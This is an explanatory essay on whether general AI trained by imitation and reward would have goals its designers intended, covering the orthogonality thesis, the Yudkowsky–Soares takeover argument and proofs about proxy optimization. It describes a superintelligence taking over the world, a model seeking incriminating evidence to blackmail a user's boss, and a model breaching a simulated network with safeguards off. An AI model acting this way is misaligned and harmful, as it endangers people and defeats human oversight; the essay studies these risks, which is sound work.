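# General AI that is not modeled on the human mind: how its goals could differ from what its designers intended

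## Human-level, human-like and the ways to build a general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, whether or not it does them as people do. Most ways of building one do not start from the human mind. Developers choose a task and a measure of success, and a computer then repeatedly adjusts the system to improve its score. The resulting system may do the task well but differ from people in how it works and what it tries to achieve. Researchers disagree sharply about whether such a system's goals would match what its designers intended, and some think human survival depends on the answer.

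A goal here is an outcome that a system's choices reliably tend to bring about across different situations. A system can have goals in this sense without having feelings or consciousness. Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and what its designers, or people generally, want it to do.

### Performance, thinking and wanting

The phrase "human-level AI" can lead readers to imagine something like a person. It conflates how well a system performs, how it thinks, and what it wants, though a system can match people in one of these without matching them in the others. Strictly, "human-level" means only that the system performs about as well as people at some range of tasks. "Human-like" means that it resembles people in how it thinks or in what it wants, and a writer who uses the word should say which.

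Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures by what they show, can perform nearly as well as people without processing pictures the way people do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that these programs can be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training, but still misclassify adversarial examples that would not fool a person. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to cause a mistake. In a photograph, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. If a classifier recognized cats by the same features as people do, an invisible change should not stop it from recognizing one. It must therefore classify ordinary pictures at least partly by some other process that usually gives the same answers as people do.

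People can understand a value without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand honesty as well as anyone. Carlsmith allows that an AI system could likewise know what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty" without having either as a motive. A system's motives are also harder to check than its performance. A bookkeeper who is honest by conviction and one who is afraid of the auditor will keep identical accounts for as long as the auditor keeps coming. The definition of a goal includes the words "across different situations" because good work in one setting is compatible with many goals.

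Carlsmith would judge whether an AI is human-like by how far the behavior of the whole system departs from a human alternative, above all in situations the system will really meet. Both an AI model's behavior and a person's come from a tangle of small mechanisms, and Carlsmith does not think it matters much that the mechanisms differ. By this standard, a model could be human-like in what it wants even if its inner workings resemble nothing in a brain. The standard is harder to apply to situations nobody has tried yet, because there is no behavior to observe, and some knowledge of the mechanisms would help.

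### Human level is not a stopping point

Human ability is limited by a brain that has to fit in a skull, a working life of a few decades, and a need for sleep. A computer program has different limits. If developers train it toward higher scores on some task, the training can continue past the score of an average person, or of the best one, for as long as the program still makes errors.

AI ability also grows unevenly. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence", which Bhatia (2026) explains in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, shows how jagged it can be.

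In November 2026 a group at Google published *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 prompts of a kind that most people can answer. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the strictest scoring required a model to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with just over 92 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*), which means it gave a wrong answer somewhere in about one family out of thirteen.

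That figure comes from an exam that is harder on AI than a random draw of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The top five models all scored 100 percent when one success among several tries was enough, so they mostly have the ability but don't show it on every try.

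A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a very different result for the same model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest simulated computer network that the institute has built to test whether AI can break in. The network has stronger security controls than an earlier one, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way through. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed in every attempt. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures what they can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

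Almost anyone can count mugs, but very few people can break into a well-defended network, and an average of an AI's performance on the two tasks would not describe its ability at either. AI performance is also uneven within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) relays estimates that agents in October completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

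Whether AI has reached human level is therefore a poor guide to when it starts to matter. A system can be worse than people at many things and still be very useful or very dangerous, because it only has to surpass enough human capabilities, not all of them, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) puts it in *An Alien Mind*. If ability keeps growing this unevenly, by the time a system catches up with people at its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them at most others.

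### Three routes, and what each takes from people

One way to build a general AI is to copy the human brain, which already has general intelligence. The most literal version, brain emulation, would scan a brain and simulate it on a computer. A looser version would use the brain's methods of learning without copying any particular person. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concerns a hypothetical "brain-like AGI" of this sort, and takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for giving it good motives. This approach copies the mechanisms behind human behavior, perhaps including those that make people care about one another. But a builder could copy the learning methods without the drives, and according to the essay, nobody has yet worked out what code would produce good social motives.

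Imitation copies behavior without copying the mechanism that produces it. Bhatia demonstrates the method on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia first invents a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark that the puzzle is solved. Each "sentence" lists the starting board in 16 symbols and then names the tile that moves at each step. Bhatia then trains a language model to continue such sentences. Predicting the next symbol amounts to predicting the next move, so if the model does this reliably from any scrambled board, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, and its internal mechanism is whatever helped it predict the next symbol.

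A developer could also train a program on the same puzzle without solved examples. The program would slide tiles at random, a few attempts would put them in order, and training would make the moves in those attempts more likely. After enough rounds, the program would solve puzzles, possibly in ways no person has used. This is selection by score, in which people choose only the task and how to score it. The program would acquire human methods, tastes and scruples only if the score happened to reward them.

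The way a general AI is built can affect its goals. A copied brain might inherit human motives. A system that imitates human behavior is at least trained on millions of examples of what those motives produce. A system that developers select by score alone has neither link to human motives, so its designers must hope that a high score and good motives go together.

### How today's models combine imitation and selection

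Today's leading systems are language models, which are trained by both imitation and selection by score. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are random at first, so the model produces gibberish. Training changes them by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly computes how bad the current output is, works out which small change to each parameter would make it less bad, and makes all those changes together.

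In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of human-written text. At every point in the text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Gradient descent lowers the average error over the whole body of text. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar, then facts, and then a good deal about how people argue, joke and lie. A model trained on the writing of chemists, lawyers and poets may end up with more knowledge than any one of them, so even imitation does not tie a system closely to the level of an individual person.

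A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well answer a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant or an agent. Some of this is further imitation, using example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and gradient descent makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a person who compares two answers, another AI model with a list of principles, or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs correctly.

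Written side by side, the two objectives look like this:

- Pretraining: make the average of −log *p*(next word) as small as possible, over text that people wrote.
- Reinforcement learning: make the average of *R*(attempt) as large as possible, over attempts that the model itself produced, where *R* is the score.

The first average is taken over human behavior. Human behavior enters the second only through what the designers managed to put into *R* and what the model retains from pretraining. This matters more as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains in capability to techniques that let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers teach models to use these steps well largely by scoring their final answers.

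Designers specify what to predict and what to reward, but they don't write the model's goals into either objective. Gradient descent finds parameters that do well by those measures, and the finished system's goals, if it has any, are a by-product of those parameters.

### The argument for catastrophe, in four steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have warned about advanced AI for many years, base their case on this gap between what designers write down and what they get. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence, would kill everyone on Earth if anyone built it with methods like today's. The *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book, highlights their description of AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the parts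 of a car, but gradient descent, like evolution, can produce something highly competent without anyone involved understanding how it works.

Carlsmith, writing in November 2025, reduces the book's core argument to four steps. In slightly different words:

1. Training with anything like current techniques will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange motives, which are there because they happened to produce well-rewarded behavior.
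2. What a system with such motives wants most is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligence with such motives could get what it wants most, because it could take over the world and then pursue its ends with great force.
4. So if people build a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will take over and leave a world that is basically worthless to them.

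Carlsmith criticizes the argument, but discussed it at length with Soares and shares part of the worry. Carlsmith was also about to take a job at Anthropic, a company that builds these models, and says the essay gives only Carlsmith's own views.

The book illustrates "worthless" with an analogy. People in their own ideal world would not spend the universe's resources on making sure that every house contained a large prime number of pebbles. A superintelligence with strange enough motives would, on this view, have about as little interest in people "staying alive and happy and free". This could be true even if it hated no one and its makers were neither malicious nor careless in what they asked for. According to the *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly that developers cannot at present aim such a system at any chosen goal, good or bad, and less that bad actors will misuse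 AI or that developers will write down a foolish objective.

The four steps make claims about both what a system wants (its strange motives) and how well it performs (taking over the world). They require that a system could become vastly more capable and still keep its strange motives, instead of reasoning its way to better ones. This assumption relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The steps don't require the system to think like a person or match people at everything.

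## Does intelligence fix what a mind wants?

The orthogonality thesis draws on an older idea, that human minds are a small sample of the minds that could exist. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about this idea in 1984, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated every mind as software and set out to prove that there are infinitely many possible minds.

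Sloman's *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002) explains that minds differ in their architecture, meaning the parts that process information and the connections between them. Some parts react automatically to a trigger. Others consider hypothetical situations and make plans, and in some animals a further layer monitors and redirects the planning. An insect may have only the reactive parts, so a flea's awareness is very different from a chimpanzee's. Sloman warns that words that fit an adult human may not fit a newborn baby, a bat or a simple robot, and "want" is presumably one of these words. Defining a goal by the outcomes that a system's choices bring about avoids part of this difficulty, because the definition assumes nothing about the system's parts.

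### Picturing a machine as a person

In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses an imagined map of every possible mind design to warn about making predictions about AI. All of humanity fits into a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. Two AI designs from elsewhere on the map might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

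People are alike for an evolutionary reason that does not apply to machines. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would favor the organ only weakly. In a sexually reproducing species, complex machinery, including the machinery of emotion, can evolve only if it is nearly universal. People can therefore predict one another quite well by asking what they themselves would do. Yudkowsky thinks the same habit misleads them about anything that does not share their design.

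Some old science fiction magazine covers show a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why an insect would find her attractive. Even if an advanced insect noticed how soft human skin is, it would have no reason to re-engineer itself to like softness if it liked hard shells. An artist might reply that it would do so anyway, but that still assumes the insect has human taste when it chooses what to like. The hope that a machine will reason its way to human values makes the same kind of assumption.

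Knowing that a machine is not a person does little to stop people from thinking of it in human terms. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people read stories about a computer whose sensors covered every square centimeter of the earth, and they still pictured it as strongly humanlike.

The warning also applies to pessimists. People who predict that "AIs will attack us" or "AIs will cure cancer" infer what a machine will do from what it could do, without considering what it would be trying to do. Yudkowsky calls this the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but that ability is no reason to expect one.

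### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its name and standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." "Orthogonal" here means that either one can change without the other changing. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which is a step toward something else. Bostrom adds a looser version, in which more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible.

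The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal may also need to be connected to a system's decision-making to count as the system's own, and making that connection takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions would prevent a highly intelligent system from having a simple and worthless goal, which is the case that worries people.

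"Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgment about which ends are worth having. Much of the later dispute is about whether a powerful mind could have that skill without the judgment.

### One planner, two goals

The argument for the thesis starts from the two parts of this narrow skill, prediction and planning. Prediction gives an agent beliefs about what would follow from each action, and planning searches for an action that leads to a preferred outcome. Neither ranks the outcomes, so the ranking that planning needs must come from somewhere else. A planner can use any ranking, so replacing one with another doesn't change its skill.

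Decision theory writes beliefs and preferences as separate terms. For each action *a*, the agent adds up over all possible outcomes *o*:

value of *a* = sum of *P*(*o* given *a*) × *U*(*o*)

*P* is the probability the agent assigns to an outcome following from a given action. The utility function, *U*, is a number representing how much the agent prefers that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

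Suppose a program controls a gate that drains a low field into a river. It predicts a 90 percent chance of a dry field by morning if it opens the gate, and a 30 percent chance if it leaves the gate shut. A farmer wants the field dry, so the farmer's copy of the program gives a dry field a utility of 1 and a flooded field 0. The warden of a bird reserve wants a marsh, so the warden's copy has those two numbers swapped. The copies are otherwise identical, but the farmer's opens the gate and the warden's leaves it shut.

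Now make both copies smarter by the same amount. A better model of the site reveals a pump that can run in either direction, which adds two actions to the list:

| Action | Chance of a dry field | Value for the farmer's copy | Value for the warden's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Leave it shut | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Open it and pump water out | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
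| Leave it shut and pump water in | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As both copies get better at their jobs, their effects on the field differ more. Learning about people would not reduce this difference either. If the warden's copy discovers that the farmer hates marshes, the discovery changes *P*, so the program now expects that the farmer may come and open the gate by hand. The discovery affects how the program ranks outcomes only if *U* already gave some weight to what farmers want.

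Real minds may not divide so neatly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same formula and notes that it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. But Tarsney calls it a substantive assumption and is skeptical of arguments that every sufficiently optimized agent must behave as the formula describes. For the orthogonality thesis, it is enough that some highly intelligent agents could work this way.

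Bostrom finds support for his orthogonality thesis in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. The thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire could override those beliefs, or a system could become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Bostrom adds that a system might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. A critic therefore has to show both that high intelligence always brings certain motivating beliefs and that no desire could override them.

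### Possible, likely, and what training produces

Readers can easily take the thesis for more than it is. People make three separate claims about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips:

- Such a mind could exist.
- If people build a superintelligence, it will probably want something about as strange.
- The methods that developers use today lead to goals like that.

The thesis supports only the claim that such a mind could exist, not that one is likely. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is usually in order of suit, and you couldn't work that out from the number of possible orders without knowing something about the factory. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote. He says that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects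 people.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a "switcheroo" between the modest claim and a stronger one makes hostile AI seem more likely than it should. Bostrom's own paper makes the two easy to confuse, because just before introducing the thesis he writes that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, and the thesis does not imply it. The claim is plausible for a system whose programmers write its goal in code, but far less obvious for a language model, which learns from human text and has no line of code in which to write a goal.

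Stuart Armstrong's *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* begins with the claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, in theory and in the physical universe. It then turns to what people could build in practice. If they can build human-level AI at all, Armstrong argues, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. Even if every step is right, the argument establishes only what people could build, not the odds of any particular result.

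Tarsney also takes the thesis to show only that intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal. The argument for catastrophe then needs the separate premise that designers will find alignment difficult, or at least cannot be confident they have achieved it before they deploy a system. Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will be difficult. The paper studies agents with randomly generated goals, but the randomness represents an observer's ignorance of what an agent wants, so it is not evidence that training treats all outcomes alike.

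*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work in which current language models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded request. The paper accepts that goals may still generalize wrongly to some degree in new environments. Moral understanding does not guarantee good motives, but it does remove the danger that a machine will carry out an order too literally because it doesn't know what the person meant.

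The thesis therefore supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's four-step argument. Their claim that training leaves an AI with strange motives needs evidence about training.

### Would a good enough reasoner see what matters?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence that is better than people at mathematics might also be better at ethics, and might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree on values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt objective moral values even if its designers wanted something else.

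For this to happen, the machine has to discover the moral truth and then act on it. *Against Coercion* itself gives a reason to doubt that the second step follows from the first. It notes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that blame makes sense only because they can. An agent could therefore know what is right and not do it, just as a con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people.

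Bostrom grants the realist, for the sake of argument, that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully comprehends them is moved to act on them. He replies that a system could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever faculty full comprehension requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom does not need to disagree, because the man could still be perfectly skilled at planning.

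In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) considers a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go. Whether it would accept the statement that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, depends on what "bad" means to it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false, and a very intelligent machine is good at rejecting false statements. If "bad" means "leaves less pleasure, net of suffering, in the world", the machine could accept the statement and still rank outcomes by games won.

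To refute the thesis, the moral realist needs a meaning of "bad" that makes the statement true and ensures that believing it would motivate anything that can plan. This is a much stronger claim than moral realism. *Against Coercion* makes it only about genuine moral agents, and a brilliant planner might not be one. Häggström accepts that moral realism leaves some issues unsettled, but does not think this defeats the argument for AI risk.

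### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a flaw in the logic of that argument. They reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. They accept both premises on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise uses it for general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, and the second for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

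Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of intelligence throughout does not save the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes hard to believe. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Someone raised with the goal of counting sand could come to see it as pointless, and an intellect far beyond the human one should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero play board games far better than any person but have no information about the world outside the board. Müller and Cannon ask how such a program could ever begin to consider that world. They still think instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

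The question about the board has lost much of its force since 2021. GPT-6.2 Astra can interpret pictures and break into computer networks, so skill at reaching given ends is no longer limited to one narrow domain. But Müller and Cannon's point about reflection doesn't depend on board games, and Häggström's reply mostly addresses that point.

Häggström argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which usually means keeping its own. It might switch under threat. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that will destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer converts, and will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer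 converts because that leads to more paperclips. If it had instead given them up because ecosystems are worthier, Häggström says, its goal had never really been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up".

If any sincere change of heart proves that the old goal was not final, as this reply implies, then final goals persist by definition, and the open question is whether real systems have any. Häggström is not sure that people do, and attributes their flexibility to confusion about what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training to produce a tangle of motives, which looks more like the human case than like a paperclip maximizer. A system like that might well revise its goals as it reflected on them, as Müller and Cannon suggest. But it would judge each revision by the motives it already had, and it would have no particular reason to end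 up with human motives unless it started with some of them.

### Knowledge and values in living things

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues against separating knowledge from values. He says the two evolved together in animals because both served survival. When a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, the taste is both a dislike and a prediction that the berry is poisonous. Vision also picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest.

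Heylighen thinks that any real-world intelligence needs filters of this kind. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways (30<sup>60</sup>), more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. An agent that tried to score every possibility would never act, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Language models avoid it by learning from human text which continuations are plausible, and Heylighen argues that they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. Heylighen sees zero probability that a model asked for a design that maximizes paperclip production would propose human flesh as a raw material, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

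The huge numbers imply that a mind must ignore nearly everything, but not that it must use human values to decide what to ignore. AlphaZero cannot examine 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> games either. It learned which positions tend to lead to a win, and concentrates on those. A paperclip maximizer would similarly need to judge what matters for making paperclips. Heylighen answers that an open-ended world is much less forgiving than a board game, and that only a rich set of partly conflicting values keeps an agent flexible enough to cope with it. That may be a good reason to doubt that a single-minded maximizer would achieve much. But a wolf also has rich and conflicting values, and they aren't human. By Heylighen's own account, natural selection tied knowledge to selfishness and a drive for dominance, so a close link between knowledge and values does not make the values good.

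Heylighen's case is stronger as a claim about what current methods produce. If a model learns both its knowledge and its values from the same human text, its goals are unlikely to resemble those of a mind picked at random from all possible minds. Putting the probability at zero is still overconfident. The same paper describes how a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. Heylighen expects developers to prevent this by training the model to refuse such actions, which would be unnecessary if learning from human text already prevented them.

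## Why a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous

A system that learns from human text may end up with goals much closer to human ones than counting sand or making paperclips. While a system has only modest power, a nearly right goal will often lead to a nearly right world. Yudkowsky and others think this stops being true once a system is powerful enough to achieve its goal as fully as possible. Part of their argument is mathematical.

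### What happens to the thing left out

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give a system a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when pursuing an incomplete proxy does more harm than good. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each a number for something people value, and assume the following:

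- True value rises, without sudden jumps, whenever any attribute rises.
- The proxy also rises with every attribute it counts, but it leaves out at least one.
- The attributes share resources. Raising any of them adds to a total cost, which has a fixed limit.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

The system may move through feasible states in any way, as long as it eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

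Take a city with a budget of 12 to divide among roads (*x*<sub>1</sub>), schools (*x*<sub>2</sub>) and clean water (*x*<sub>3</sub>), where

true value = ln *x*<sub>1</sub> + ln *x*<sub>2</sub> + ln *x*<sub>3</sub>

With the natural logarithm, ln, every doubling of a service adds the same value, about 0.69. An extra unit therefore adds less value when a service already has plenty, and losing the last of the clean water is a disaster. The city lets a program control its budget using the proxy ln *x*<sub>1</sub> + ln *x*<sub>2</sub>, which leaves out water because nobody found a good way to score it. At the start, 1 unit goes to each of the two scored services and 4 go to water, with 6 left over.

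| Roads | Schools | Water | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

The program first spends the idle money, which raises both the proxy and true value. Anyone who checked on it then would have found it working well. After that, it can spend more on roads and schools only by spending less on water. The proxy keeps rising, but once water gets less than about 0.11, the city is worse off than before it had the program. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.03 and lowers true value by 2.27.

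Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar rise and fall in true value in a model of a website that recommends content. The model has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety, and the well-being of the community. True value eventually falls no matter which two of these the proxy counts.

### When the loss becomes a disaster

An attribute left out of the goal can fall to its minimum without making the outcome worse. If the city valued only the sum of the three amounts, spending (6, 6, 0) would be worth 12, the same as (4, 4, 4), so leaving water out of the goal would do no harm.

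Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. For any level of true value, the set of states that are within the resource limits and at least that good must be compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either beyond those limits or bad. Optimizing any incomplete proxy will then eventually push true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. It holds if value and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, the resources needed to raise an attribute by one more unit never approach zero, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. The logarithms in the city example behave this way.

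The outcome depends heavily on the floor. Suppose the law guarantees at least 0.5 units for water. The program then stops at (5.75, 5.75, 0.5), worth 2.81, well short of 4.16 but twice what the city started with. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises this problem with the theorem, which implies that a proxy would make things worse if things could get bad enough, but perhaps they can't. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

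Neth's own condition compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. A system that maximizes the proxy will then leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. With the water law in force, the city that starts at (1, 1, 4) does not meet this condition, but a city that starts at (4, 4, 4) does. People therefore have more to lose when they are already doing well in ways the objective leaves out.

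The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something for the others. But real goods often depend on one another. If the road builders drink the city's water, past some point cutting the water means fewer roads, so even a program whose goal leaves out water will maintain some of the supply. As long as an AI needs people to run its power stations, it has a similar reason to keep them healthy.

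### Counting everything, but wrongly

A goal can be dangerous even if it includes everything people care about. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study goals that reward every attribute people value but trade them off differently. If the city's program maximizes ln *x*<sub>1</sub> + ln *x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1 ln *x*<sub>3</sub>, which gives water a tenth of its true weight, it spends about (5.71, 5.71, 0.57). True value is then 2.93, which is short of the best possible but still better than at the start. If it instead maximizes *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.99*x*<sub>3</sub>, which gives water almost its full weight but ignores diminishing returns, it spends nothing on water. In this example, a small mistake about the shape of human values does more damage than a large mistake about their weights.

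Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds in which the attributes have limits. A state is efficient if no attribute can be raised without lowering another. A goal that rewards every attribute can drive true value down to a given level if and only if some efficient state is at least that bad. Their example is an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some weightings of the two, it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

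An AI's goal can match people's preferences in most cases and still be dangerous. Two switches at a railway junction have four combined settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A controller could rate the other three exactly as people do but rate the collision highest, so it would choose the collision despite matching people's ratings for 75 percent of the settings. Cross and colleagues show that when the possible states vary continuously, a goal this harmful exists no matter how little disagreement the designers allow.

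These proofs show that bad goals exist, but they don't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the goal they construct for the continuous case "not particularly natural", and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The city's program has a more ordinary fault. Its designers didn't construct it to do harm, but only left out something they couldn't measure.

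### Is human value fragile?

In 2009, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that human value is fragile because losing even one of certain components would leave the future worth almost nothing, however much of the rest survived. Yudkowsky does not think every component is this important, but thinks more than one is. An example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that shared every human value except boredom might work out the single best experience and repeat it forever.

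Value in the city is fragile because adding the logarithms of the amounts is equivalent to multiplying the amounts, and a product collapses when any factor approaches zero. With a plain sum, losing one component removes only that component's share. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on how human goods combine. The example of boredom suggests that some of them multiply, because a thousand years of joy is worth much less if the same minute repeats throughout. But one example doesn't show how many goods combine this way, and people also value many things that seem to add up.

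Carlsmith has not yet seen a rigorous version of the theoretical case, and finds the sketches by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and by Yudkowsky and Soares insufficient. Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal argument starts from the fact that two measures can agree on familiar options but disagree on extreme ones. If the measures are unrelated among extreme options, the world that scores best on the wrong measure is on average no better, by the right measure, than a world picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone.

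Carlsmith nevertheless accepts the conclusion for a system that ranks long-term outcomes and optimizes extremely hard for the one it ranks highest. Such a system would leave a nearly worthless world unless its values were exactly right or gave real weight to a set of values that was. Motives that restrict actions instead of ranking outcomes might be less fragile. A system that mainly wants to prevent suffering, or that cares how things go by the standards of others, can also have slightly odd values without causing a horrific outcome. Most discussions also assume that a single optimizer acts unchecked. Many people feel that a balance of power would help, though Carlsmith hasn't seen a strong account of why.

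Yudkowsky now relies less on the fragility claim. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says today's methods are too crude to produce a goal that is only slightly wrong, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music. He thinks a likelier failure is a goal that looks roughly right in training but, outside training, is best satisfied by something completely different from what the designers intended. If he is right, fragility would become the main problem only after training had improved enough to produce goals that are nearly right.

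### Would the same argument condemn our descendants?

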